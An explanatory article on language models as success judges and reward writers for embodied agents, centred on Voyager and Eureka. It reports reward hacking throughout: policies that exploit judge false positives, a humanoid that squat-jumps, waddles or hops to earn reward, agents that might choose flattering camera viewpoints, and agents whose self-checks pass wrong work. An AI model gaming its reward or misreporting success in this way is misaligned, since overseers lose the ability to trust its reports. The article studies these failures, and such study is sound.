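# Language models as success judges and reward sources for embodied agents

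## Why learning agents need a judge, and what a language model can supply

An embodied agent is a program that perceives and acts in a physical or simulated world, such as one that controls a robot or a video game character. Many embodied agents learn by trial and error, which requires a way to tell which trials went well. The rules of chess determine who won, but an open-ended game or a kitchen has no rules that define success. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models such as GPT-4 as judges, which decide whether the agent succeeded at a task or score how well it did. They also use vision-language models, which take in images or video along with text.

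### An agent that has to gather wood

An agent in a survival game might be told to "gather wood". It receives images of the screen and responds with key presses and mouse movements. The agent chooses actions based on its observations using a policy, which is now usually a neural network. A policy π assigns a probability π(a | o) to each action a given an observation o. When a tree is straight ahead, an untrained policy might assign 10% to walking forward and 1% to swinging the axe.

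Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities. The agent makes a complete attempt at the task, called an execution (papers also use "rollout" and "trajectory"). Something outside the policy then produces a number, the reward, for the whole execution or for each step. The training procedure adjusts the network so that actions leading to more reward than usual become more likely, and the cycle repeats. After many thousands of executions, the policy has moved towards behaviour that gets more reward, whether or not the designers intended that behaviour.

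The simplest reward for this agent is a sparse one: 1 when a log enters its inventory and 0 otherwise. This matches the goal exactly but is hard to learn from. Suppose an untrained policy happens to fell a tree about once in 10,000 attempts. Nearly all early attempts then receive 0, so training has no signal for which of them were better. A dense reward also gives credit for progress, such as a little for getting closer to a tree and a little more for each blow that lands.

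How much this matters depends on how often the agent succeeds before training. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives an example from outside robotics, using models that solve puzzles by generating video. With a success-only reward, performance on mazes rose from 66.1% to 72.9% over 1,000 training steps, but performance on FlowFree, a harder puzzle, only went from 2.4% to 2.5%. Sparse rewards don't always fail, however. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent steers a laboratory instrument to a target orientation. With a reward of −1 per step and +100 at the target, it learned more slowly than with a dense reward but reached the same final performance.

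Dense rewards have their own problem. If the wood-gathering agent earns a point for every second it spends near a tree, the best policy is to stand next to a tree. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, presents the standard remedy, which goes back to work by Andrew Ng and colleagues. The designers keep the original reward r and add a bonus f of a particular form:

f(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

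The bonus for each step can be γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s is the current situation, s′ is the next one, Φ is a number for how promising a situation is, and γ is a factor at or just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If Φ is minus the distance to the nearest tree and γ is 1, a step towards the tree earns as much as a step away loses, so pacing back and forth earns nothing. Bonuses of this form leave the best policy unchanged. But someone has to supply Φ, and most tasks have no known formula for how promising a situation is.

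### Why open worlds come without a reward

Some worlds have no built-in goal to reward. Minecraft, for example, sets its players no end goal and no storyline (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023, *VOYAGER*). Even where the goal is clear, the information needed to check it is often unavailable. A game stores how many logs of wood the player has, and reading that number from its internal state gives a ground-truth measure of success. In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) can check "gather wood" and other tasks this way, but only in research environments. Commercial games generally don't expose their internal state.

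For commercial games, the SIMA Team wrote checks by hand. Some use software that recognises text on the screen, such as a pop-up that announces a new item. Others apply rules to pixel colours or to the agent's key presses. These checks take little compute to run, but people have to write them, and they can only detect outcomes that leave a recognisable mark on the screen or in the agent's actions. An earlier version counted a success as soon as the right text appeared. The newer one requires, where applicable, that the text stay up for several seconds, which favours an agent that stops when it has finished over one that reaches the goal only briefly. For tasks that no such rule could capture, the team showed each video to five human raters, because raters do not always agree.

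Success is harder to check for robots, because a kitchen has no memory that a program can read. The control program gets camera images and readings from the robot's joints. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the conventional solution for putting a bowl on a plate as a distance to the target plus a success condition such as "bowl resting on the plate, gripper open". Each new task needs its own distance and condition, so the effort grows with the number of tasks.

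Experts aren't especially good at writing these formulas either. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) cites a survey of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners in which 92% reported designing rewards by manual trial and error and 89% said the results were sub-optimal.

Designers are often trying to put plain common sense into the formula. In *MOTIF*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) give the example of an agent that has to open a locked door. Any person who came across a key would pick it up, but nothing in the agent's experience connects keys with doors. They argue that writing down such knowledge for each task does not scale, whereas a language model has already absorbed a great deal of it from the internet. The same is true of knowledge about axes, trees and logs. All the methods that follow assume that a language model may know enough to tell good play from bad, even if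 it could never play the game well.

### Four things a language model can supply

Judges differ in what they return and when they are used. Timing gets less attention, but it determines whether the language model is available to judge the agent when it does something new.

The most direct judgment a language model can supply is a verdict of done or not done. If the task is to get wood, for example, the judge receives the task and a description of the agent's state after the attempt, and answers yes if the inventory lists a log. Voyager, the Minecraft agent of Wang and colleagues, uses GPT-4 as this kind of judge. When GPT-4 answers no, it also advises the agent on what to do differently. Voyager consults the judge between attempts and trains no network weights, so the judge remains part of the finished system. A verdict can also serve as a sparse reward in reinforcement learning. *Harnessing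 VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) uses a vision-language model this way during training and leaves the model itself unchanged. It argues that a specially trained judge typically needs large robot datasets and considerable work to construct examples of failure.

A score carries more information than a yes-or-no verdict. A judge that sees a video of each attempt might give 90 to an agent that walks to the nearest tree and chops it down, 60 to one that gets its log after a long detour, and 20 to one that only finds the tree. In SIMA 2 the judge is Gemini, Google's family of models, which rates the agent's latest executions during training from 0 to 100 and counts 50 or more as a success. Other judges score progress moment by moment. Liang and colleagues note that such an estimate can serve as the potential Φ in the formula above, so that an instruction like "gather wood" yields a dense reward without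 anybody measuring the distance to a tree.

Language models, like people, may find it easier to compare two situations than to grade one. The judge only has to choose the better of two, such as "you pick up a log" and "you bump into a tree". To turn these preferences into a reward, researchers collect many of them and fit a reward model, a smaller network that assigns each situation a number, with higher numbers for preferred situations. The usual method predicts each preference from the difference between the two numbers. If the reward model gives the log 3 and the bump 1, it predicts that the judge prefers the log with probability e²/(1 + e²), about 88%. Adding 100 to both numbers doesn't change the prediction, so the numbers are meaningful only relative to each other. Motif, which Klissarov and colleagues tested on the dungeon game NetHack, collects all its preferences before the policy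 starts to train. After that, the language model is no longer used and the reward model stays fixed.

The last option is for the language model to write code that computes the reward. For a wood-gathering task, it might write a function that gives 0.1 for each metre the agent moves closer to a tree and 1 for each log it gains. Ordinary software runs this function at every training step, without calling the language model. In Eureka, by Ma and colleagues, GPT-4 writes the code before a training run and revises it between runs based on the results. People can read and correct reward code line by line, which they can't do with a score from a neural network. But the function needs the distance and the log count as inputs. Commercial games don't expose these variables and a robot's cameras don't measure them directly, so reward code is best suited to simulators.

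The judge may be present when the agent acts (Voyager), only during training (SIMA 2), or only before a given training run begins (Motif and Eureka). A judge that scores new executions can at least observe any odd behaviour the policy has developed, whereas a reward fixed in advance has to score behaviour that nobody had seen when it was built.

### How a judge can be wrong

A false positive is a failed attempt that the judge rewards as a success. For example, an agent that needs to collect a log fells a tree but walks off without the log, and the judge answers "done" because the video shows the tree falling. A false negative is a successful attempt that the judge fails to reward, perhaps because the log went into an inventory that never appeared on screen.

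A judge's accuracy can mislead early in training, because nearly every attempt fails. Suppose the policy succeeds in 50 of 1,000 attempts, and the judge is right about 90% of the successes and 90% of the failures. It then rewards 45 successes and 95 failures, so about two thirds of the reward goes to attempts that produced no wood.

Whether a judge's errors ruin the training depends on which failures it passes. If it errs at random one time in ten, a success is still rewarded nine times in ten and a failure one time in ten, so the policy keeps moving towards success, only more slowly. But if the judge passes the same kind of failure every time, such as felling the tree and leaving the log, that failure would be rewarded more reliably than gathering wood. It is also easier, so the policy would learn to do it instead. False negatives are generally less dangerous, but they can still do harm.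 When successes are rare, each one the judge misses is a large share of the useful signal, and the policy will stop using any method of gathering wood that the judge never recognises.

Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Repeated false positives from the judge can cause it, but it can also happen when the judge answers its prompt correctly. For example, if the prompt mentions only gathering wood, the judge would be right to report success for an agent that tears down the player's own wooden house. The policy doesn't need any notion of cheating, because training strengthens whatever behavior earns reward.

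There is some evidence that this happens with learned judges and real robots. Liang and colleagues report a finding by Tian and colleagues that learned reward models over-reward robot behaviour that human evaluators reject because it is unsafe or only superficially resembles the task. They also cite CriticHack, a test in which training a policy against a fixed learned reward can raise both the task success rate and the rate of wrong-object failures, so the success rate alone can hide the problem. This result fits their broader view that the accuracy a judge needs depends on its use. Picking the best of several finished executions only requires the judge to rank them correctly, but a reward used for training has to stay accurate even as training pushes the policy toward behaviour that the reward scores too highly.

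Suppose the wood-gathering agent has finished training and its designers switch off the judge. The goal began as a sentence in a prompt, which a model turned into verdicts, scores, preferences or code. The agent no longer receives any reward, but it still walks up to the tree. Where is the goal now, and which of the judge's errors did the agent learn along with it?

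## Voyager: a language model that checks its own work in Minecraft

Voyager is the easiest case in which to look for the goal, because its network weights never change and it stores what it learns as program code that anyone can read. GPT-4's verdicts determine which code Voyager keeps, so a mistaken verdict can affect what it saves.

### From task to stored program

Voyager runs three GPT-4 instances with different prompts: a task proposer, a code writer and a judge. The task proposer's prompt states the overall goal of discovering as many diverse things as possible. It also lists the agent's inventory, health and surroundings, and the tasks it has completed or failed. GPT-4 replies with one short task, such as "Mine 3 wood logs".

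The code writer turns that phrase into a JavaScript program. The program calls ready-made functions, such as one that finds and mines a given block, so Voyager never deals with key presses or pixels. The code writer also receives the five stored programs that best match the task, and the new program can call them. Running the program in the game produces a new state for the agent, a log of progress messages (such as a note that the agent is two planks short) and, if the code crashed, an error message.

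The judge then writes out its reasoning about the new state and answers true or false. If the answer is true, Voyager stores the program in its skill library and asks for a new task. If it is false, the judge also writes a critique, and the code writer tries again using the critique, the log and any error message. After four failed rounds, Voyager adds the task to its list of failures and moves on, though the task proposer can suggest it again later.

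GPT-3.5 writes a short description of each stored program so that it can be found later, and another model turns the description into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. In 309 test lookups, the right program was among the five closest matches 96.5% of the time. Voyager will therefore probably find a program for later tasks once it is in the library, even if it should not have been added.

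The policy here is GPT-4 plus a growing folder of programs. Only the folder changes.

### One task, as the judge reads it

The judge's prompt gives GPT-4 seven worked examples, including one for the task "Craft a wooden pickaxe". For any task, the judge gets the task itself, some general advice from GPT-3.5 on how to do it, and a text listing of the biome, time of day, nearby blocks, health, hunger, position, equipment, inventory and contents of known chests.

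In the pickaxe example, the inventory holds one crafting table, six spruce planks and four sticks. The agent has gathered enough for a wooden pickaxe but failed to craft it. The example answer notes this, gives the verdict false, and includes a critique saying to craft the pickaxe at the table with three planks and two sticks. If the code writer adds that step in the next round, the inventory then lists a wooden pickaxe, the judge answers true, and the program goes into the library.

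The judge gets no image. It also doesn't get the program, the progress log or the agent's state before the attempt. That matters little for the pickaxe, because having one is very close to the goal itself. Other examples in the prompt rely on weaker evidence:

| Task | What the text shows afterwards | Verdict in the prompt | How the same text could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine 3 wood logs | 2 oak logs and 2 spruce logs | Success | The agent may have had the logs already |
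| Kill 1 zombie | 1 piece of rotten flesh | Success | The flesh may come from an earlier zombie |
| Eat 1 item of food | Hunger bar at 20 out of 20 | Success | The bar may have been full all along |
| Plant 1 wheat seed | Farmland and wheat nearby | Success | The field may belong to a village |
| Deposit useless items in a chest | 28 inventory slots still in use | Failure | The judge applies a limit of 20 slots that the task never mentions |

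The problems in the last column follow from the judge's inputs, and Wang and colleagues don't report how often they occurred. Most of them arise because the judge isn't given the "before" state, which would be easy to supply. *Odyssey* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a later Minecraft agent that runs on Voyager's simulation environment, and its judge receives the changes in the inventory after an action. A wrong verdict also does less harm in that system, because its library of 223 skills is ready-made and the verdict affects only the agent's next plan.

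The information available to the judge also limits which tasks Voyager attempts. One rule in the task proposer's prompt excludes tasks that need information beyond the player's status to verify, such as placing four torches or digging a hole of a certain shape. It bans all placing, building, planting and trading, so the wheat example in the table is for a task that Voyager's own rules exclude. In practice, the agent's goal is to discover diverse things that show up in a text description of the player. The code writer's prompt also mentions that the completeness check relies on the final inventory, so the code writer has a description of the test it must pass. Wang and colleagues report no case of GPT-4 exploiting this.

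### What the 73% drop measures

The main evidence for the judge's value is an ablation, which reruns the system with one component removed. The complete Voyager, using a March 2023 version of GPT-4, collected 63 different items within 160 prompting iterations, or rounds of code writing. Without the judge, the code writer gets four rounds at every task and then moves on, whether or not it has succeeded. This version collected 73% fewer items, or about 17 if the baseline is 63. Removing the progress log or the error messages reduced the count less. Wang and colleagues ran three trials per method.

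The item count comes from what the agent collected or made, so a lenient judge can't inflate it. The drop is probably too large to be noise, even with only three trials. It shows that Voyager works far better with this judge than without it.

The ablation doesn't show how often the judge is right. It removes the verdict and the critique together, so the system also loses its signal to stop. At four rounds per task, 160 iterations cover only 40 tasks, whereas the complete system moves on as soon as a task succeeds. Some of the 73% drop must come from rounds spent on tasks that were already finished, and a simple script that counted inventory items might have recovered part of it. A judge that was wrong one time in five could also have produced a large gain. The paper doesn't compare the verdicts with a ground-truth signal from the game, which would be needed to measure accuracy.

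Two other results in the same paper suggest that the judge depends heavily on the rest of the system. Reflexion, an earlier agent design that reflects on its failures in words, was given the same judge but no task proposer or library. It was told only to explore the world and get as many items as possible, and it ended each of three trials with five items. AutoGPT, which breaks a goal into subgoals and counts a subgoal as done when its program runs without an error, collected between 11 and 25. The comparison is loose because the agents differ in several ways, but a judge seems to need a task it can check. The judge also can't make up for a weak code writer. Voyager got 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when GPT-3.5 did, with GPT-4 as the judge in both cases.

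*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) did measure a language model's accuracy as a judge. It had the model check plans for stacking blocks and compared the verdicts with those of a program that verifies such plans exactly. The model judged 61 of 100 plans correctly. It accepted 54 of the 55 valid plans, but also 38 of the 45 invalid ones. The 61% is not an estimate of the accuracy of Voyager's judge, which has an easier job because it reads the result of an attempt and doesn't have to predict whether a plan will work. Still, a judge that accepts nearly everything would score well on valid work, and an ablation like Voyager's might not reveal this.

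### Missed successes and faulty programs

Wang and colleagues describe only one kind of wrong verdict, a false negative. The judge sometimes failed to recognise spider string, which spiders drop when they die, as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider. The code writer then receives a message that its working program failed, and has up to three more rounds to rewrite it. If the judge keeps missing the string, the program never enters the library and Voyager lists the task as too hard. The error wastes effort and leaves the library without a skill, but a later attempt can repair both.

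A false positive lasts longer because Voyager stores the program, which later tasks can retrieve and new programs can call. A flawed program can be stored even when the judge is right about the attempt, because the judge checks the agent's state after one execution, while programs in the library need to work from many starting points. The code writer's prompt asks for generic, reusable functions, but the judge never receives the code, so it can't check for that.

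One of the five stored programs that Wang and colleagues print has this problem. The program, craftWoodenPlanks, checks the inventory for a log and mines one if there isn't any. But after mining, it never checks which type of wood it got, so the variable for the type stays empty and the request for planks fails. If the agent already has a log, the program works. A run that started with a log would therefore be correctly judged a success, and the program would enter the library with the bug. The bug is mild, because the failed run leaves a log in the inventory and a second call succeeds.

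*When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026) studies the effect of accumulating bad skills in agents that work at the command line and write down skills as they go. Without a check on which skills were saved, the agent improved as its collection grew, peaked, and then lost most of its gains. Deleting a bad skill afterwards didn't undo the damage, because the agent had already drawn on it to write later ones. Voyager also writes new code from retrieved programs. Wang and colleagues found the opposite trend over their 160 iterations, with progress levelling off when they removed the library. Both can be true if the decline begins only after enough skills have accumulated, but nobody has run Voyager long enough, and examined its library closely enough, to know.

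The 2026 paper's remedy is to withhold each new skill until it passes a format check, a replay on held-out tasks with and without the skill, and a review by a language model. A replay from an empty inventory would have caught the bug in craftWoodenPlanks.

### What changed when the judge got screenshots

Voyager banned building tasks because GPT-4's interface accepted only text. To build a house and a Nether portal, a gateway to another part of the game, Wang and colleagues had people take over the judge's role and describe what was wrong with the structure. In *VoyagerVision*, Smyth and Suglia (2025) replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o, which accepts images, and gave all three GPT-4o instances a screenshot from the agent's point of view. They removed the ban on building and rewrote the judge's examples around a wooden pole three blocks high.

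The agent tried to build five structures ten times each, with half of the attempts in a completely flat world and half on normal terrain. The judge reported 20 successes in the 50 attempts, and a manual check confirmed 18 of them. The agent succeeded with poles in 7 of 10 attempts, stairs in 6, walls in 2, pyramids in 2 and portals in 1. Both false positives were pyramids, for which the judge had reported four successes.

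Both errors in the 20 cases were pyramids wrongly counted as successes. Only four pyramids were counted as successes, too few to estimate an error rate. The task called for three square tiers of decreasing size, each centred on the one below, and a single screenshot can't show the far side of such a structure. That probably explains the errors, but Smyth and Suglia don't say what was wrong with the two pyramids.

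Judging from images is also difficult because the agent being judged controls the camera. The code writer's prompt requires the agent to look at the finished structure from at least four blocks away, standing on a two-block column of dirt. The agent should move if something blocks the view, but the code writer often ignored this instruction. Smyth and Suglia list poor viewpoints among the system's limitations. This is a nuisance in a system without training, but a policy that earned reward from such screenshots could drift towards viewpoints that make its work look better than it is.

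Screenshots made little difference on tasks Voyager could already do. The original system needed an average of 6, 11 and 21 iterations to make a wooden, stone and iron pickaxe. With GPT-4o, it needed 11, 19 and 25 using text alone and 9, 19 and 27 with screenshots, and in each GPT-4o version only two of three runs reached iron within the 30 iterations allowed. Smyth and Suglia suspect that the GPT-4o versions were slower because the prompts were tuned for the older model. Screenshots probably add little to an inventory task because the text already contains the answer. In open-ended play, the agent completed an average of 2.75 different structures in 50 iterations, over 12 runs.

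### How well newer models judge themselves

All of these Minecraft judges are old models now. *S3Gym* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test of a somewhat different ability. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, played seven text games and estimated how many points each move would earn, without seeing the game's real score. The test covers 116,117 moves.

The model's accuracy in predicting whether a move would earn points varied widely between games. It was 88.1% in a version of Plants vs. Zombies and 49.6% in a chess-like game where the model has to work out how the pieces move and where they will stand. In the chess-like game, the model expected points and got none on 36.5% of all moves. The high figures overstate the models' skill, because many moves in those games earn nothing and always predicting zero would often be right. Comparing the low figures with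 Voyager is somewhat unfair, because Voyager's judge gives its verdict after the program has run. Even so, the low figures fit the Minecraft evidence, where judgment is also worst when the outcome depends on exact positions or hidden rules.

Shi and colleagues also found that more accurate judging in one stretch of play did not predict a better score at the next evaluation (correlation −0.01). An agent also has to use the verdict to play better, which GPT-3.5 couldn't do as Voyager's code writer.

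Outside games, *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studies ten command-line agents. They checked their work after 99.5% of complete attempts, and the errors they found were real 92.7% of the time on average, but many wrong answers passed the check. The work they did after their first complete attempt, including finding and repairing errors, still raised their accuracy by an average of 25 percentage points. In *OpenSkill* (2026), a model writes its own tests for the skills it stores, and these tests also erred mostly by accepting wrong work. Of the 33 cases in which they disagreed with the real tests, 25 were false positives, including 12 near misses that passed most of the real tests.

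Where researchers have compared self-checks with actual outcomes, the errors have mostly been false positives. Voyager's designers noticed a false negative instead, possibly because a stuck agent is easier to notice than a faulty program in a library.

### Prompts and programs

Voyager's task proposer chooses the next task according to a goal stated in one sentence of its prompt, and changing that sentence takes effect immediately. Smyth and Suglia changed the goal from discovering diverse things to building them, and their agent began building poles and walls. They also had to supply images and new examples, but they didn't have to undo any training.

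The stored programs contain only ways of reaching goals that the judge once approved. They are still named after their original tasks, as in catchFiveFishSafely, and they work without the judge. Wang and colleagues tested the library in a new world with an empty inventory, on four tasks Voyager had not met before. AutoGPT, which has no judge of this kind, failed all 12 attempts on its own but succeeded in 4 of 12 with Voyager's library. The library let another agent use the results of the judge's verdicts as code, but it didn't give that agent goals. A fishing program runs only when a prompt or another program calls for it.

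When Voyager's judge wrongly approves a program, the faulty code enters the skill library, where people can read it. Anyone who spots the bug in craftWoodenPlanks can fix it by changing a line or two. SIMA 2 instead uses Gemini's scores to update the network's weights, so a judging error there can't be fixed by editing a line of code.

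## Eureka: a language model that writes reward code

Like Voyager, Eureka has GPT-4 write programs that people can read. But Eureka's programs are reward functions for training a neural network, which then acts without them. Correcting a mistake in the reward code therefore doesn't change the robot's behaviour until someone retrains the network.

### From one sentence to 400 reward functions

A search starts with a short task description, such as "to make the humanoid run as fast as possible", and a fitness function F, which scores how well a trained policy does the task. For the running humanoid, F is the distance gained at each step. For a robot arm at a cabinet, F is 1 if the door has opened past a set threshold and 0 otherwise. The benchmarks that Ma and colleagues used came with these human-written functions, which read the simulator's internal state.

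GPT-4 receives the description and the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the agent observes, so it knows which variables it can use, such as the position of each fingertip. It doesn't receive the formula for F or the reward function that the benchmark's designers wrote. The search then runs in rounds:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently of each other. Some crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
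2. Eureka trains a new policy on each function that runs, always with the same learning algorithm and settings.
3. F scores the policies, and Eureka selects the reward function whose policy scored highest.
4. Eureka sends that function back to GPT-4 with a text summary of how training went, and GPT-4 writes 16 revised versions.

After five rounds, Eureka returns the best reward function from any round. It searches for the reward R that maximises F(A(R)), where A(R) is the policy that training produces from R. Ma and colleagues ran five separate searches per task, for a total of up to 400 reward functions. Each search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 GPUs.

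Eureka measures success with F, a ground-truth signal, rather than GPT-4's judgment, so a language model's false positives can't mislead the search as they could in Voyager. GPT-4 can still write a bad reward function, but Eureka evaluates the resulting policy with F.

Ma and colleagues call the text summary reward reflection. GPT-4 has to write each reward as a sum or product of named components, and the summary lists the values of every component and of F at regular points during training. It comes with advice to rewrite the whole reward if success stays near zero, and to rescale, rewrite or drop any component that hardly changes during training.

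In one search for the humanoid, the reward had a component for speed and one for the height of the torso. During training, the speed component rose from about 1 to 204, while the height component stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 concluded that the height component had little effect, rescaled both components and added a penalty for effort. The best F score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. Eureka trains only one policy per candidate reward, so part of a gain this size could be due to chance.

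Across the nine tasks from the IsaacGym simulator, the average normalised score fell by 28.6% when GPT-4 received only the values of F and not those of the individual reward components. The drop was larger for robots with many joints. F can show that a reward function is poor, but not which part to change. Two rounds of 16 functions, with revision in between, also outperformed a single round of 32.

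### When the sentence and F disagree

Eureka selects reward code by its score on F, so F overrides the task description when the two conflict, as they did in some of Eureka's own tests. The benchmark describes the DoorCloseInward task as opening a closed door, but F counts a success when the variable door_handle_dist is below 0.5. This variable is presumably the gap between the two handles of a double door, which is small when the door is closed. DoorCloseOutward has the same conflict, and DoorOpenInward has the reverse.

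A reward function that followed the sentence would therefore score close to zero and Eureka would discard it, so the policy's goal comes from a line of code that GPT-4 never saw. GPT-4 did have a hint about the intended goal, because the description also contains the task's name, which agrees with F. The advice to rewrite everything when success stays near zero would push GPT-4 in the same direction.

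Success checks in other robot benchmarks have similar problems. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for robots, cites an analysis of failed attempts in a system called OpenRUA. In about a quarter of those attempts, the check contradicted the instruction or required something the instruction never mentioned.

### Better than the experts' rewards

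Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 robots. Nine tasks came with IsaacGym, and the other 20 came from Dexterity, a benchmark in which two robot hands do things like stack blocks or pour from a kettle. For comparison, they trained policies on the benchmark designers' own reward functions. They report that Eureka outperformed these expert rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%.

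The 83% is 24 tasks out of 29, and it includes ties: Eureka matched or beat the expert reward on all nine IsaacGym tasks and on 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks. The normalised score is

(Eureka − Sparse) / |Human − Sparse|

where each term is a value of F, and Sparse is the result of using F itself as the reward. A score of 0 means no better than training on F directly, and 1 means as good as the expert's reward. Some scores were enormous (one cabinet reward reached 11.98), so Ma and colleagues limited each task to between 0 and 3 before averaging. Even so, a single task at the limit adds about 7 percentage points to the average improvement.

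The comparison favours the experts in that the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for their rewards. But Eureka had the advantage of using F to choose among hundreds of reward functions, while each expert had one published attempt. Some of the expert rewards were also weak. The one for the kettle task reached 11% success, and Eureka reached 91% when it used that reward as a starting point. Ma and colleagues suspect that people are good at naming the variables that matter but worse at combining them into a formula.

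Luck in a single training run probably doesn't explain the result, since Eureka trained policies on each final reward five times and averaged the results. Eureka also produced a policy that spins a pen between the fingers of a simulated hand. The policy first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, then learned the sequence of poses that makes up a spin. A policy trained on the spin from the start couldn't finish one cycle.

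### A penalty that shrinks with speed

Ma and colleagues illustrate Eureka with a reward function for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. After GPT-4's revisions, the reward at each step is

reward = 0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × distance − 0.2 × penalty

Rotation is close to 1 when the object is near the target orientation, and distance is close to 1 when a fingertip is near the object. The penalty is for spinning the object too fast. Below a speed of 0.5 it is zero, and above that it is

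penalty = exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5))

| Speed of the object | Penalty as printed | Deducted from the reward | Penalty if the formula were 1 − exp(…) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| 2.5 | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 1.00 |

The printed penalty is backwards because it is largest just above the threshold and almost disappears when the object spins fast. A hand that turns the object at 0.6 can avoid the penalty by slowing down or nearly avoid it by speeding up.

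An earlier version of the same function had a similar error. It added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so the reward rose as the fingers moved away. GPT-4 fixed that term in a revision.

GPT-4 wrote another backwards penalty in a separate search, for a hand with the same kind of task. The penalty was exp(−10 × (speed − 5)) above a speed of 5, and GPT-4 explained that it applied to large angular velocities. In fact, it is largest just above 5 and almost zero by 6. The F score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43. For this task, F counts how many target orientations the hand reaches in a row and doesn't measure speed. The gain may be chance, or the new term may have helped for some unrelated reason. Either way, Eureka had no reason to reject the function based on F.

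Reward reflection wouldn't have exposed the mistake either, because the penalty component would be near zero both for an object under good control and for one spinning wildly. A person who reads the formula and tries two speeds in it finds the problem at once.

Reading the reward code can also change how we interpret a success. On a hand-turning task, one of Eureka's rewards beat the expert's (a normalised score of 1.45) but correlated negatively with it. Ma and colleagues present such cases as evidence that Eureka can discover principles that run counter to human intuition. In the code, the rotation term is largest when the four numbers that store the object's orientation, called a quaternion, are the negatives of the target's. That looks like a sign error, but reversing the sign of all four numbers gives the same orientation, so the apparent discovery may be a bug that happens to reward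 the right result.

### What people saw that F missed

F for the humanoid measures only forward progress, so any gait that covers ground quickly scores well. Ma and colleagues tried a version in which a person watches the robot and writes comments in place of the automatic summary. In this version, GPT-4 wrote one reward function per round instead of 16.

The robot first learned to move in squat jumps, so the person asked for running. GPT-4 added rewards for alternating legs and an upright torso, but the robot began to waddle like a duck with its torso close to the ground. When GPT-4 penalised a low torso, the robot hopped on one foot. GPT-4 then discouraged hopping but left out the penalty for a low torso, and the person had to ask for it back. Each gait earned reward in an unintended way, and the person noticed each one by watching the robot.

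Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students not involved in the research two videos in random order, one of this robot and one of the best robot from the ordinary search. A large majority preferred the robot trained with comments, although it ran a little slower and so scored lower on F, the measure that guides Eureka. The study covers one task and one pair of videos, so it can't show how often people's preferences differ from rankings by F.

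### How generated rewards fail

Later work has examined the reward functions that don't work. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write rewards for small grid worlds, where an agent might have to find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. They found two common types of failure.

One way a reward function can fail has been called reward flooding. In one case, the function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, reaching the goal about 5% of the time. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, 50 steps in any direction add up to as much. A bonus of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) would prevent this, but Eureka doesn't restrict GPT-4 to that form. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad function from Eureka can therefore change which policy is best, as well as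 make the best policy harder to learn.

The other common failure is a mismatch with the environment's interface. For example, the language model uses the wrong number for an action or reads a variable that doesn't exist. Giving the model a complete description of the interface is a simple remedy. When Wang, Tang and colleagues did this, their checks found no invalid actions or undocumented variables in the functions they evaluated.

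Their repair method resembles reward reflection. The agent trains briefly on a new reward function, simple rules detect signs of trouble, and the language model gets a warning with the results. In the key-and-door task on an 8×8 grid, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time with only the built-in reward, 58.3% with a single generated function and 97.6% after up to three rounds of repair. Agents trained with a handwritten reward reached 100%.

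The specific warnings may not have contributed much. A version without them, but with a general list of common mistakes in the prompt, reached 87.6%, compared with 68.6% for a version with only the training numbers. When the first prompt also included the interface description and the list of mistakes, repair had no statistically clear benefit for any of the three language models on either of two tasks.

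Success rates varied far more between reward functions than between training runs. Retraining agents on one fixed function gave success rates with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, compared with 47.5 across ten different generated functions. This helps explain why Eureka writes 16 functions at a time. Simple search may be enough. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared methods like Eureka using the same feedback and training budgets, and a combination of a few simple design choices did significantly better than the earlier methods it tested.

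One of the rules also raised false alarms. It flagged reward hacking whenever the average reward was high and the success rate was below 20%. The walking and running tasks have no success signal, so their success rate was always zero and the rule flagged them in every round. Without a suitable F, the language model tried to repair rewards that had nothing wrong with them and removed useful parts. For a one-legged hopping robot, the repaired rewards led to an average return of 525, compared with 882 for the built-in reward with the same number of attempts.

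*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) estimates that, on the 20 Dexterity tasks, training collapsed with 21.2% of Eureka's reward functions and the policy gamed another 10.4%. High failure rates for Eureka favor the rival method that the paper proposes, but the numbers are plausible for a system that writes many functions and keeps one. Selecting by F removes most functions that produce no useful policy, but it can't remove one that earns a high F score in an unwanted way.

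### A judge that watches the robot

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) targets that last kind of failure. Its system keeps Eureka's cycle of writing, training and revising, but uses a vision-language model, GPT-5, instead of F to pick the winner.

GPT-5 first divides the instruction into subtasks. It uses seven for a humanoid that has to walk up to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. It then writes reward functions with a component for each subtask. After training, it scores videos of each policy from 0 to 1 on every subtask and explains each score. The reward function with the highest average score is selected, and GPT-5 uses the explanations to revise both the subtasks and the code.

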